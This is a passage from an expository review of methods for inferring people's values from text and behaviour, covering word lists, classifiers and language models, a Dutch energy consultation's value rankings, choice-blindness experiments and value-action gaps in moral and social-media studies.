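The test favoured the context-specific lists, because the annotators had built them from the same collections that supplied the 200 opinions. It is good evidence for using such a list in the decision it was made for, but it provides little evidence about other uses. For example, finding out whether someone has the same priorities in energy policy as in health care would require values that apply to both.

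### From word lists to language models

Once researchers have a list of values, a program can look for them in new text. Researchers first drew up a dictionary of words for each value, such as the Moral Foundations Dictionary, and the earliest programs counted how often those words occurred. This works badly when people express a value without using any of its listed words. "Someone's got to keep the economy going", another reason from the COVID-19 consultation, would match a dictionary entry for prosperity, but the sentence about loneliness implies health without mentioning it. Later versions also counted words with similar meanings.

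The next generation of classifiers learned from examples that people had labelled. *Identifying the Human Values behind Arguments* (Kiesel, Alshomary and colleagues, 2022) provided 5,270 arguments and a scheme of 54 values for this purpose, and competitions in 2023 and 2024 made the task standard. These classifiers need many labelled examples and tend to do worse on subjects they were not trained on. Few municipalities could afford to label thousands of opinions before each consultation.

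Since about 2024, researchers have increasingly given a language model the text and a list of values and asked which of them the text expresses. Senthilkumar, Homayounirad and Siebert (2025), in *Leveraging Large Language Models to Identify the Values Behind Arguments*, hope that this will help people who disagree find common ground.

A language model can also identify values without being given a list. Chen, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Growth First, Care Second?*, gave GPT-4o 5,728 dilemmas from advice forums on Reddit, each with two options, and asked it to name the main value behind each option. The model produced 2,288 different values, which the researchers grouped into four broad ones, such as "security and stability". Two of the researchers checked 800 of the model's answers, and both accepted 92 percent.

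The checkers judged whether a suggested value was appropriate, so that figure does not measure accuracy. Several values may be appropriate for the same option. Someone who moves to a big city may want fulfilment, freedom or a better job. Two people could accept "fulfilment" when shown it, even if neither would have thought of it.

### How far readers agree

A program can't match every reader if the readers disagree among themselves. Researchers usually measure their agreement with a statistic called kappa:

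kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Kappa is 1 when readers always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than they would by chance. In *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* (2026), pairs of annotators read 1,000 Russian texts and chose the most prominent of Schwartz's ten values in each, agreeing 62.4 percent of the time. With ten labels used about equally often, they would agree about 10 percent of the time by chance, so kappa is (0.624 − 0.10) ÷ 0.90 = 0.58.

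Two models had agreed on a label for each text. At least one of the two annotators chose that label for 95 percent of the texts, but both chose it for only 61 percent. A developer could report either number as the models' success rate.

Agreement was much lower for the Dutch energy consultation. In *Taking a SEAT*, Dobrinoiu, Marcu and colleagues (2025) asked five computer science students to read 50 of the residents' reasons and mark which of 20 general values each expressed. Their agreement had a kappa of 0.014, barely better than chance. They agreed far more on the topics of the reasons, with a kappa of 0.51.

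The researchers then asked a language model to predict each student's labels, and scored it as follows:

F1 = 2 × (values that both named) ÷ (values the model named + values the student named)

If the model names five values, the student names three, and two match, F1 is 4 ÷ 8 = 0.5. With only the text and the list of values, the model averaged 0.217. Its average rose to 0.35 when it was also given the student's labels for the sentiment, emotion, argument and topic of that text and of nine similar ones. In that setting, its best score for any student was 0.444. Adding only one of these four kinds of label generally did not help.

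The model was small, and a current one would probably score higher. But any program that gives the same answer for every reader would still fail to predict how most of these students interpreted the text, because they saw different values in the same sentences. The study predicts how a particular reader will interpret a text, not what the resident who wrote it cares about.

Other researchers report high agreement. In *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026), two annotators reached a kappa of 0.81 on which values were present in 240 texts written by a language model, which may express values more plainly than a resident who jots down one line about solar panels. Dobrinoiu and colleagues also reminded their students that the task was subjective and that labels should reflect their own perspectives, which encouraged some of the disagreement. Still, these students labelled the kind of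 text that a government would want to analyse, and their results are a reason not to rely on a single annotator.

### For or against

A text can mention a value in order to reject it. If someone writes that tradition has held women back, a program that detects only mentions of tradition will group them with people who defend it. For *Investigating Human Values in Online Communities*, Borenstein, Arora and colleagues (2024) therefore trained two classifiers. The first estimates whether a text expresses one of Schwartz's values, and if it probably does, the second estimates the writer's stance, from strongly against to strongly in favour. They applied both to posts and comments from 11,616 Reddit communities and averaged the results for each community.

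Tradition came up often in the religion and atheism forums, and the stance towards it was negative in both. Posts in the vegan forum were strongly against conformity. Supporters of monarchy also wrote a lot about tradition, but the classifier labelled their stance negative too, which is hard to believe. It may have misclassified complaints that traditions are disappearing as complaints about tradition itself.

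Borenstein and colleagues tested the stance classifier on 200 posts and comments. Two annotators labelled each one positive, negative or neither. Their agreement had a kappa of 0.47, and they settled their disagreements by discussion. The classifier reached an F1 of 0.72 on the texts with a clear stance. It probably makes more mistakes in ordinary use, where it also has to score texts without one.

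In consultations, a resident's vote often helps to interpret her written comment, because it rules out some readings that the comment alone would allow. If she votes for wind turbines and writes about the landscape, she may mean that the turbines will hardly spoil it, or that it matters less than clean energy.

### When texts and surveys disagree

If texts reveal people's values, we might expect the results to match surveys. Borenstein and colleagues found that the more often a US state's forum mentioned tradition, the more religious (correlation 0.63) and conservative (0.55) the state was in surveys. The comparison counted mentions of tradition whether writers favoured or opposed it, so it shows that people in religious states write more about tradition but not that they support it.

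The match disappeared when Borenstein and colleagues compared countries. They collected posts in the main local language from forums for 32 countries, translated them into English and compared the values they found with those from a questionnaire. The correlation averaged −0.03 across the ten values. They report that Havaldar and colleagues, who had earlier used a word list to look for values in tweets, also found no correlation with survey data.

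One explanation is that the people who write are unusual. Reddit's users differ from a country's population, and the researchers kept only posts and comments with at least ten upvotes, so they mostly saw opinions that other users liked. Consultations have a milder version of this problem because taking part and giving reasons are optional, and people who write several sentences about wind turbines may care about them more than their neighbours do. Liscio and colleagues add that a list based on residents' opinions may miss what matters to health workers.

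Texts and surveys may also measure different things. A survey measures how important people say security is to them, while forum posts show how often they bring it up. Someone who lives in a safe town may consider security very important but never write about it. The classifiers also make enough mistakes to hide a weak relationship if there is one. Borenstein and colleagues conclude that online behaviour should not be used as a direct proxy for offline behaviour.

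The surveys may still be wrong. Liscio and colleagues cite research by Boyd and others in which values inferred from Facebook posts and other free writing predicted more of people's real-world behaviour than values from a questionnaire did. A country's average also doesn't show whether one person's writing matches her survey answers.

### The writer and the text

Friedman, Benkler and colleagues (2024), in *Bottom-Up and Top-Down Analysis of Values, Agendas, and Observations*, built a program that extracts values from texts and checks whether other texts support or contradict them. It scored an F1 of 0.97 on one standard test of the second task. Human judges could not distinguish the values it extracted from those extracted by people. The researchers regard the extracted values only as "plausible value implications" of a text, and they warn against attributing them to its author or using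 them to pass moral judgement on authors or to classify individuals.

In one example, the researchers analysed interviews in which mothers in India explained why a woman might give her newborn cow's milk instead of colostrum, the thick first breast milk. The program identified the view that colostrum is dirty, but a mother who mentions this may believe it herself or may be describing what her neighbours think. The program is designed to record whether the author or someone else in the text holds each view, but the researchers did not report how often it gets this right.

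A citizen who explains her own vote is more likely to be expressing her own views, but she may still leave out her main reason. A resident who opposes wind turbines because she fears for the price of her house may write about the landscape because that sounds less selfish, or she may care about both and mention whichever came to mind first. A careful annotator will label her sentence "landscape preservation", which is correct for the sentence even if the landscape hardly matters to her.

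## A Dutch energy consultation: when choices and reasons point to different values

A resident may fear for the price of her house but write about the landscape. Her words alone won't reveal this, but an observer who also knows what she chose can at least compare the two. In a 2020 energy consultation, residents of Súdwest-Fryslân gave both their choices and their written reasons. Siebert, Liscio and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating Value Preferences in a Hybrid Participatory System*, used this evidence to ask whether choices or reasons should count for more when they conflict. Liscio, Siebert and colleagues (2024) corrected and extended the work in *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems*, and both papers give priority to the reasons people state.

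Their method ranks a person's values by adding up points and applying a few rules to what the person wrote. It is not inverse reinforcement learning, because it has no reward function, no sequences of actions and no model of noisy choice. The researchers turned to text partly because of Armstrong and Mindermann's proof that behaviour alone can't separate people's values from their mistakes.

### A hundred points and a reason

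Earlier sustainable-energy projects had met public resistance, and the municipality wanted residents to help shape its next policy. Forty-five citizens helped draw up six options. In April and May 2020, 1,376 people divided 100 points among them. The website then invited participants to explain why they had given points to each option they chose, and 876 people wrote 3,229 motivations.

The task was demanding. *When Digital Mass Participation Meets Citizen Deliberation* (Itten and Mouter, 2022) lists the advantages and drawbacks of each option. For example, building a few large wind farms would protect the landscape elsewhere, but people living nearby might face noise and falling house prices. Some participants said that dividing points was difficult, or that the questions were too complicated for people who knew little about energy. An odd division of points may therefore reflect confusion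 more than values.

The value labels came from a master's thesis. Kaptein (2020), in *Participatory Value Evaluation as a Tool for Value Extraction and Opinion Mining*, describes how four annotators began with 589 labels of their own and eventually settled on 18 values. The later studies kept five of the most common:

- cost-effectiveness (money should be well spent)
- nature and landscape
- leadership (someone should take charge)
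- cooperation
- self-determination (residents should make their own decisions)

This leaves out the fair distribution of benefits and burdens, which the annotators found 185 times. A resident who cared most about fair distribution would still get a ranking of only the other five values.

The table shows how many motivations for each option mentioned each value. Bold marks counts of 20 or more.

| Option | Average points | Cost | Nature | Leadership | Cooperation | Self-determination |
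|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The municipality takes the lead | 29.1 | **90** | **50** | **349** | **80** | **35** |
| 2. Residents do it themselves | 21.7 | **85** | **29** | **40** | **131** | **305** |
| 3. The market decides | 9.4 | **102** | 11 | **42** | **35** | 7 |
| 4. Large-scale generation in a few places | 15.0 | **85** | **269** | 13 | 17 | 8 |
| 5. Investing in storage | 13.0 | **89** | **27** | 11 | 13 | **20** |
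| 6. Becoming a major energy supplier | 4.7 | **58** | **47** | 3 | **31** | 16 |

### From points to a ranking

The simplest of the five methods uses only the points. It treats a value as relevant to an option if at least 20 motivations for that option mention it, and then adds up:

score of a value = sum of the points given to the options it is relevant to

Suppose a resident gives the six options 10, 20, 30, 20, 0 and 20 points. Self-determination is relevant to options 1, 2 and 5, so it scores 10 + 20 + 0 = 30. The last column of the next table shows the effect of also counting her written reason.

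| Value | Relevant to options | Score from points | Score after her reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost-effectiveness | All six | 100 | 70 |
| Cooperation | 1, 2, 3, 6 | 80 | 50 |
| Nature and landscape | 1, 2, 4, 5, 6 | 70 | 70 |
| Leadership | 1, 2, 3 | 60 | 60 |
| Self-determination | 1, 2, 5 | 30 | 30 |

Cost-effectiveness is relevant to every option, so it comes first, or ties for first, in everyone's points. From her points alone, she seems to put it first and cooperation second.

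The two most popular options cause a bigger problem because all five values are relevant to both, so points given to them raise every score equally and can't affect the ranking. On average, participants gave these options about half of their 100 points. Someone who gives all 100 to "the municipality takes the lead" ends up with a five-way tie between the values. In the average ranking from points, leadership shares last place with self-determination, even though "the municipality takes the lead" was the most popular option and 349 of the motivations for it mention leadership. The cut-off of 20 gives those 349 mentions no more weight than the 35 mentions of self-determination.

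Relevance also doesn't show whether an option promotes or harms a value. Nature counts as relevant to becoming a major energy supplier, so a resident who gives that option points gets a higher score for nature, even if she is willing to sacrifice some of the landscape. Liscio and colleagues suggest that future versions make this distinction.

Finally, the ranking from points relies on the assumption that a resident supports an option for the reasons its other supporters commonly gave in writing. If her reason is unusual, her points and her words will seem to conflict even though she has been consistent.

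### Letting the reasons correct the points

The second method ignores the points and counts how often a person's motivations mention each value. If the resident above explains only option 3 and mentions only leadership, then leadership ranks first and the other four values tie for second.

The other three methods combine points and reasons. One starts with the ranking from points and uses the reasons only to break ties. If two values have the same score and the person mentions just one of them, that value ranks higher.

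Another gives reasons priority over points. The resident's points rank cost-effectiveness, cooperation and nature above leadership, but leadership is her only reason for supporting option 3. The method concludes that the higher-ranked values are not relevant to option 3 for her. Nature was not relevant to it anyway. Cost-effectiveness and cooperation each lose the 30 points she gave that option, which produces the last column of the table. Leadership rises from fourth place to third. It still ranks below cost-effectiveness and nature, neither of which she mentioned, because the correction applies only to the option she explained. (The printed algorithm would also remove a value that she mentioned alongside leadership, if that value ranked higher. This contradicts the paper's description and is probably a slip.)

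The last method detects conflicts between the reasons a person gives for different options. Suppose another resident gives 50 points to option 1 and mentions only leadership, 30 points to option 2 and mentions only self-determination, and 20 points to option 4 without explaining why. Her first reason suggests that leadership matters more to her than self-determination, and her second suggests the opposite. The method assumes that each reason applies only to the option it explains, so self-determination no longer counts for option 1, and leadership no longer counts for option 2.

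The combined method applies this rule first, then gives reasons priority over points, and finally breaks ties. Here are the second resident's scores:

| Value | From points | After comparing her reasons | After giving reasons priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost-effectiveness | 100 | 100 | 20 |
| Nature and landscape | 100 | 100 | 20 |
| Leadership | 80 | 50 | 50 |
| Cooperation | 80 | 80 | 0 |
| Self-determination | 80 | 30 | 30 |

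The middle column shows a weakness of comparing the reasons with each other. Only the two values she mentioned lose points, so cooperation, which she never mentioned, moves ahead of both. The next step corrects this, putting leadership first and self-determination second. Cost-effectiveness and nature remain tied because she mentioned neither.

### How far apart the two rankings were

Liscio and colleagues used the Kemeny distance to compare the ranking from points with the ranking from reasons. For each pair of values, the distance increases by 2 if the two rankings put the pair in opposite orders, by 1 if only one of them has a tie, and by 0 if they agree. Five values make ten pairs, so the maximum distance is 20.

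The average distance was 8.0, with a standard deviation of 3.5. Much of that distance probably comes from ties rather than from people choosing one thing and saying another. The annotators found the five values 2,098 times, or about 2.4 times for each person who wrote anything, which makes it hard to rank all five.

The first resident's two rankings are 12 apart. Half of that distance comes from the three values that ranked above leadership in her points but below it in her words. The other half comes from ties among the four values she didn't mention. A resident who mentioned none of the five values would have a distance of 10 if her points produced no ties, even though she had said nothing that conflicted with her choices. Two random rankings without ties would also be 10 apart on average.

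The figure of 8.0 therefore mixes real conflicts with missing information and with reasons that differ from other people's, so it doesn't measure the value-action gap. Dividing points in a survey is also closer to voting than to conduct, since a resident can give 40 points to local energy production without putting a solar panel on her roof.

### Comparing the methods with human readers

To see which method worked best, the researchers asked two people who knew the consultation to judge individual participants. Each evaluator read a participant's points and motivations and decided which of two values mattered more to that person, or whether both mattered equally. In 281 of their 1,047 judgements, the evaluators said they didn't know.

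They agreed on 122 of the 269 comparisons that both judged, or 45 percent. Their kappa was 0.247, which statisticians conventionally call fair, but it is low for a standard against which to test a method.

On the 122 comparisons where the evaluators agreed, the combined method matched them 2.64 times as often as the points alone did, so the points alone matched them at most 38 percent of the time. The 2022 paper reported a ratio of 3.31, but it counted cooperation as relevant to option 4, where only 17 motivations mention it. Both ratios probably exaggerate the difference for ordinary comparisons, because the researchers selected pairs of values on which the methods diverged.

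Counting reasons without using the points worked about as well as the combined method. Liscio and colleagues expected this because the combined method gives reasons priority. Using only comparisons between a person's reasons worked slightly worse than using the points, perhaps because this can favour values the person never mentioned.

The test favours methods that use the motivations, because the evaluators read them too. If the resident who fears for her house price writes only about the landscape, the method and the evaluators will probably both put the landscape first, and both may be wrong about her values. The evaluators could also see how participants divided their points and might have given that more weight, so the result suggests that people find a written reason more informative than a division of points. But nobody asked the participants whether they recognised themselves in either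 ranking, so the test can't show which one reflects their values.

The choice of method also matters for policy. Kaptein suggests that if leadership turned out to be the dominant value, the municipality might treat that as a mandate to take charge. Counting reasons ranks leadership first on average, while the combined method ranks it fourth, not significantly different from the values ranked just above and below it. The two methods matched the evaluators about equally well.

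### Do people's reasons show what they value?

The researchers had a philosophical argument for trusting reasons over points. In *The Afterlife*, Scheffler (2012) describes valuing something as a combination of attitudes. Someone who values the Frisian landscape believes that it is valuable, is liable to be upset if turbines spoil it, and feels that being upset is justified. She also tends to treat damage to the landscape as a reason against a plan when she is deciding what to do.

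Siebert and colleagues build on the last of these attitudes. They argue that if people decide by weighing their values, those values should appear in the reasons they give. In their example, Alice values online privacy but may still post a photo of herself speaking at a conference, because recognition matters more to her in that case. But if privacy never enters her deliberations, she probably doesn't value it.

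The example of Alice is convincing, but the method needs a stronger claim than the example supports. If Alice never considers privacy in any relevant situation, that is good evidence that she doesn't value it. It is much weaker evidence when a resident doesn't mention cost in one sentence about wind turbines, because she may have weighed the cost carefully and still left it out. She may have found it too obvious to mention, or thought one reason was enough when the website asked her to explain her choice.

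Scheffler's account also concerns whether a person values something, not how she ranks it against other things. Two residents may each mention the landscape once, although one would be heartbroken to lose the view and the other would get used to the turbines within a month. The method gives the landscape the same score for both residents. Their emotions, which Scheffler counts as part of valuing, might distinguish them.

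The psychologist Jonathan Haidt raised a more basic objection in 2001, when he argued that moral choices come from intuitions rather than reasoning. On this view, people often judge first and look for reasons afterwards. A resident might dislike the idea of a wind farm as soon as she hears of it, and only then think of the landscape, the cost or the birds. She may sincerely value whichever of these she writes down, even though it didn't produce her choice.

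Liscio and colleagues reply that they treat valuing as deliberation because they want to support public participation and make it more legitimate, not to model how individuals make moral decisions. This is a reasonable aim, since a council can respond to an argument about the landscape but can do little with an unexplained feeling. But a ranking made for this purpose describes the reasons people are willing to offer the council, and calling it a ranking of their held values requires a further assumption.

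Haidt's view and Scheffler's are partly compatible. If being upset at the prospect of turbines is part of valuing the landscape, then a quick, unreasoned reaction can express a value the person holds. Her later explanation of that reaction may be correct, but it may also be plausible and wrong without her or the reader noticing.

### Arguing for the opposite view

Experiments on choice blindness show how easily this can happen. Researchers secretly swap what someone has chosen for something else, then ask her to explain the choice. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* describes the first such experiment, in which participants chose the more attractive of two faces. In 3 of 15 rounds, the experimenters used a card trick to hand participants the picture of the face they had rejected. Participants missed 87 percent of these swaps at the time. Some explained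 their choice by pointing to features that only the rejected face had, so those features can't have been the reason for the original choice.

People might be more careful about moral questions. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, tested this with 160 people they approached in a park. Each participant rated 12 statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). About half rated statements about general principles, such as whether society should put people's welfare above their personal integrity. The others rated statements about current issues, such as whether the government should be allowed to monitor e-mail and internet traffic to fight crime and terrorism.

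The questionnaire was on a clipboard, and some of the statements were printed on a lightly glued slip of paper. When the participant turned the page over, the slip stuck to the back of the board, exposing reversed versions of the statements underneath but leaving the ratings in place. Someone who had strongly agreed that the government should be forbidden to monitor e-mail now seemed to have strongly agreed that it should be permitted. The experimenter then asked the participant to read out and explain three answers, two of them reversed.

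Participants noticed 44 percent of the reversals of general principles and 50 percent of the reversals of current issues, even counting reversals where they only said afterwards that something had seemed wrong. In all, 69 percent of participants accepted at least one reversal. Many of them then argued clearly and coherently for the opposite of what they had said a few minutes earlier.

The reversals people missed moved their ratings by an average of 4.4 points on the nine-point scale, so not all of the original ratings had been close to neutral. People noticed reversals more often when their original rating was more extreme, but they still missed 31 percent of them when that rating was at either end of the scale. Those who described their moral opinions as strong in general noticed no more reversals than the others. Politically active people noticed more reversals on current issues than on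 general principles.

If an analyst had ranked these participants' values by counting how often they mentioned each one, the slip of paper could have changed the ranking. A woman will probably mention safety if she explains why the government should monitor e-mail, and privacy if she explains why it shouldn't. Both explanations could still be sincere. She may hold both values and find them hard to rank, in which case the trick changes which one she talks about, and so the analyst's count, without changing what she values.

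The experiment shows that a clear and confident explanation is not enough to establish that the reason came before the choice. It doesn't show that people usually invent their reasons, because participants noticed about half of the reversals and the experimenters had deliberately separated the explanation from the original opinion. Nobody altered the answers in Súdwest-Fryslân. Residents there were also writing about policies that would affect where they live, which may have made them more careful than people filling in a survey during a walk.

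### Showing people the conflict

When a participant's points and reasons suggest different values, the researchers propose asking them about the difference, as the software assistant does with Amber in the COVID-19 consultation example. If the software has misread them, they can correct it. If the conflict is real, perhaps because they made different assumptions about which values an option serves, they can reflect and then change their points or add to their reasons.

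This would come closer to identifying held values than either ranking does, because the person would have thought about the result and accepted it. Liscio and colleagues cite research involving people with chronic illnesses (Lim and others, 2019) as evidence that reflecting on one's values can raise awareness and change perspectives.

Asking everyone would take time, and the extra effort might discourage people from taking part. The researchers therefore suggest starting with the people whose two rankings are furthest apart. They tested this in a simulation in which a language model learned to label the motivations, starting with those of 10 percent of the participants. In each round, it received the correct labels for another 39 people whose rankings differed most. These labels came from the existing annotations, not from the participants.

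This brought no clear benefit. The model learned about equally fast when the researchers picked people at random or picked the motivations whose labels the model predicted with the least confidence. With any of the three strategies, a model trained on about 30 percent of the motivations labeled texts nearly as well as one trained on all of them.

One likely reason is that the distance between the rankings is large for people who wrote very little. The strategy kept selecting participants who had written fewer motivations than average, and their short answers gave the model less to learn from. Liscio and colleagues suggest that the distance may not be a good way to choose whom to ask. It might work better to count only the pairs of values that the two rankings put in opposite orders and ignore the ties.

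The simulation tested how to train the software, not whether reflection settles conflicts. In *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements*, Hernández-Sánchez, Criado and colleagues (2026) later treated the estimated rankings as the participants' value systems and sorted people into groups that could each agree on shared priorities. These agreements suited individuals considerably better than a single agreement for everyone did. But they measured how well an agreement suited someone by how close it was to that person's estimated value system, so this didn't test the estimates either.

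A real trial would need to guard against choice blindness. Siebert and colleagues illustrate their proposal with a program that tells a user: "Privacy is more important than social recognition to you. Is that correct?" In the park, the experimenter summed up the reversed answers similarly, with questions beginning "so you do agree that", and participants accepted the summary about half the time. People may even adopt the view they have just accepted. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (Taya, Gupta and colleagues, 2014) reports that, in earlier experiments, people could come to like the swapped option more within seconds. A program that inferred someone's motivation incorrectly might therefore persuade her that the inference was right.

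The program could also push people to be more consistent than they need to be. A resident who loves the landscape may vote for large wind farms because she thinks climate change will do more damage than turbines. Her points and her words conflict only if the program assumes that anyone who cares about the landscape must vote to keep turbines out of it. If it prompts her to resolve the conflict, she may delete the sentence about the landscape, and the council would not learn that she supports the wind farms despite the damage she expects them to do.

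Researchers could address some of these problems in a trial by asking participants to rank the five values before showing them any estimate. They could then show some participants their own estimated ranking and others someone else's. If both groups accepted what they saw equally often, their agreement would be weak evidence of their values. The researchers could also record what participants changed when they revised their answers, and ask a month later whether they still agreed with the change.

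## When conduct and stated values were compared: moral experiments and social media feeds

The residents of Súdwest-Fryslân divided points and wrote reasons, but the researchers did not record what the residents later did about energy. To measure a value-action gap, researchers need to observe both what people say and what they do. Psychologists have compared questionnaire answers with everyday behaviour. They have also compared moral choices that some people made for real with the choices others made when they only imagined the same situation. On social media, researchers have compared what people click on with what they say they want to see.

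### How well questionnaires predict behaviour

In *Values and Behavior*, Bardi and Schwartz (2003) studied how closely people's scores on Schwartz's ten values match common behaviours that express those values. The match was strong for tradition and stimulation (wanting novelty and excitement), moderate for hedonism, power, universalism and self-direction, and only marginal for security, conformity, achievement and benevolence. Lee, Bardi and colleagues, in *Are value–behavior relations stronger than previously thought?*, describe the relations found in earlier research as usually weak to moderate.

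Psychologists often call a correlation of about 0.1 weak, 0.3 moderate and 0.5 strong. If value scores and behaviour both follow bell curves, this is what those numbers mean for a prediction about one person:

| Correlation | Variation in behaviour explained | Chance that someone above average on the value is also above average on the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1% | 53% |
| 0.3 | 9% | 60% |
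| 0.5 | 25% | 67% |

Correlations between stated values and conduct can be small even if most people don't betray their values. Someone who values tradition may skip a family dinner because she is ill, or because she also values her work. Imprecise measurement also lowers the correlations. If only 70 percent of the variation in each measure reflects real differences between people, a true correlation of 0.5 will appear as 0.35.

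Bardi and Schwartz suggest that normative pressure, meaning other people's expectations, may explain why some values relate to behaviour less than others. In a hypothetical office, half the staff care a lot about helping colleagues and half care little. When nobody expects them to help, 90 percent of the first group and 40 percent of the second stay late to help a colleague, so the correlation between valuing help and helping is 0.52. When the manager announces that she expects everyone to help, the figures rise to 98 and 90 percent, and the correlation falls to 0.17 although nobody's values have changed.

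Under that pressure, an observer learns almost nothing from seeing someone help, because only 52 percent of the helpers come from the group that cares a lot. Refusals are rare but much more informative, since 83 percent of those who refuse come from the group that cares little. A questionnaire is more useful than conduct for telling the helpers apart, as long as the pressure to help doesn't also affect the answers.

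Lee and colleagues propose that a value relates more strongly to behaviour in people who consider it more important. Someone who puts tradition above all else will probably follow it in most circumstances, while someone who finds it mildly important will be swayed more by convenience. A single correlation for the whole sample averages over both kinds of people. If the proposal is right, questionnaire answers will predict behaviour better for people's highest values than for their other values.

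Correlations can also help explain why people behave as they do. *Applying Personal Values to Unveil Motivations Underlying Behaviors*, a meta-analysis (a study that pools earlier results) of helpful and harmful behaviour, proposes relating a behaviour to the whole structure of values. For example, if people who donate publicly tended to score high on power and low on benevolence, status would be a plausible motive. This would be evidence about donors in general, but any one donor might still give out of kindness.

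### Twenty pounds and another person's pain

FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues (2012), in *What we say and what we do*, gave 20 participants £20 each and let them spend it on protecting someone else. Each participant, called the Decider, met a second volunteer and felt a mild sample shock. The two then went to separate rooms. In each of 20 rounds, the Decider could pay up to £1 to weaken the volunteer's next shock, and the full £1 cancelled it. The Decider then watched a video of the volunteer's hand reacting. At the end, a random draw multiplied the Decider's remaining money by up to 10, so someone who never paid could leave with £200.

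The volunteer was actually working with the researchers, and the videos were recordings of earlier shocks. The researchers excluded four other people who seriously doubted the set-up. Another 26 people only read a short description of the experiment and said what they would do.

| | Real choice | Imagined choice |
|---|---|---|
| Average amount kept, out of £20 | £12.52 | £1.53 |
| People who kept any money | 100% | 7% |

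People were also bad at predicting the difference. Of 88 people in a separate survey, 74 percent expected participants to keep less money when the choice was real.

The table exaggerates the contrast, because the two groups answered different questions. People given the written version were asked whether they would spend their £20 to stop the shocks or keep it. The average and spread of their answers match what we would see if two of the 26 kept everything and the other 24 kept nothing. Deciders in the real version could compromise and did, paying an average of £7.48. That money would have been worth about £41 to them after the draw if every multiplier from 1 to 10 was equally likely. An observer could reasonably say that their conduct showed some concern for the volunteer, though less than the imagined choices suggested.

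FeldmanHall and colleagues then tried three more imaginary versions, each closer to the real one. The first was a longer written description, and the second took people through the 20 rounds on a computer. In the third, 15 people also met the volunteer and felt the sample shock, but had to imagine the money and the volunteer's shocks. The amount people kept rose with each version. The researchers detected no difference between the amounts kept in the third version and in the real experiment, but with so few participants they could easily have missed a difference of about £3.

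So people kept about as much imaginary money as real money once the situation was vivid enough. This is hard to reconcile with the researchers' suggestion that "money on the table" had the overriding influence. The sample shock may have mattered, because Deciders rated their pain at only 3.25 out of 10 on average, and someone who only reads about "painful" shocks may imagine something much worse.

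### One mouse or five

Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018), in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, studied a real choice from which participants gained nothing. They adapted the trolley problem, in which a runaway tram will kill five people unless someone diverts it towards one. In the laboratory, a participant could let five mice receive an electric shock or press a button to shock one mouse instead. The shock was fake, but participants didn't know this. A separate group of 83 people only imagined the situation.

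People who only imagined the choice were twice as likely not to press the button as those who faced it in the laboratory, according to the abstract of *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*. Whether this means people behave worse than they say they will depends on the moral view used to judge them. Someone who judges actions by their results will think the people in the laboratory did better, because pressing the button meant fewer mice would suffer, while someone who thinks it is wrong to harm one animal for the sake of others will think they did worse.

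Participants had also answered hypothetical dilemmas in an online questionnaire, so the researchers could compare each person's answers with their conduct. People who preferred reasoning from outcomes were more likely to say they would press the button for the imaginary mice, but no more likely to press it in the laboratory. The dilemmas were about human lives, and the shock was much less serious than death, but these differences can't fully explain the result because the same answers did predict people's choices about imaginary mice.

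The hypothetical answers did predict how people felt and thought about the real decision. *People Make Different Moral Choices in Imagined Versus Real-Life Situations*, from the Association for Psychological Science, reports that Bostyn sees a "disconnect" between hypothetical judgment and real-life behaviour, but also thinks that the dilemmas measure something closely related to real moral thinking and that research with them is still crucial.

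Other psychologists questioned how much the experiment shows. Bialek (2019) rejects the view that hypothetical dilemmas reveal little about real moral decisions. Colman, Gold and Pulford (2019), in *Comparing Hypothetical and Real-Life Trolley Problems*, point out that they had already compared real and imagined trolley problems in several studies. They add that Bostyn and colleagues had changed the victims to mice and the harm to a shock. They also distinguish judging an action from performing it. A person may think pressing the button is right but be unable to do it, or press it and later think it was wrong.

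### Hypocrisy, poor prediction or different questions

Hypocrisy, or wanting to look moral without giving anything up, does not explain all of these gaps well. It would fit the first comparison in the money experiment, where promising £20 cost nothing. But the people who met the volunteer and imagined the money could also have looked generous for free, and they kept about as much as the real Deciders. Hypocrisy fits the mouse experiment even less well, because neither choice benefited the participants.

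People may instead be sincere but bad at predicting what they will do. FeldmanHall and colleagues mention the hot–cold empathy gap, in which a calm person misjudges how she will act when emotional or tempted. They argue that when a description is short, people have to imagine most of the situation and fall back on the rule against harming others. The more detailed versions support this, and show that an imagined choice can be good evidence about conduct if the description includes enough of the circumstances.

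A third possibility is that a short scenario and a real situation raise different questions. Someone reading the scenario may mainly consider whether it is acceptable to hurt a person for money. In the eleventh round, the Decider has to consider whether 40 pence is enough this time. She can sincerely believe that hurting people for money is wrong and still make many small exceptions.

The experiments can't show which explanation is right for any one person. In FeldmanHall and colleagues' study, different people made the real and the imagined choices, so nobody was observed contradicting themselves. The Deciders rated themselves as more responsible for the volunteer's pain than the experimenter or the volunteer, so they weren't simply blaming the set-up. But the study doesn't report whether they approved of what they had done.

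A real choice, or a very realistic imitation of one, is clearly better than a short questionnaire for predicting how much someone will pay to spare a stranger a shock. To find out whether she thinks the amount was right, a researcher would have to ask her. Her answer would be more useful after the experiment than before it, because she would know what the choice involved, though she might also want to justify herself.

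### What Twitter users engaged with and what they wanted

Social media platforms infer, on a huge scale, what users want from how they behave. In 2023, Twitter (now X) ranked posts by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as replying, reposting or lingering on a post for at least two minutes. This method treats engagement as a revealed preference, because it assumes that users who react to a post want to see more like it.

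Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, tested that assumption with 806 American users in February 2023. They used a browser extension to collect the first ten posts Twitter's algorithm would have shown each user, and also collected the ten most recent posts from accounts the user followed. They showed the user both sets in random order and asked about each post, including what emotions it expressed and whether the user wanted to see posts like it.

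This table shows the share of political posts of each kind, from an earlier version of *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*:

| Political posts | Most recent posts | Twitter's ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Expressed anger | 52% | 62% |
| Expressed hostility to the author's political opponents | 38% | 46% |
| Came from the reader's own political side | 48% | 50% |
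| Came from the other side | 11% | 16% |

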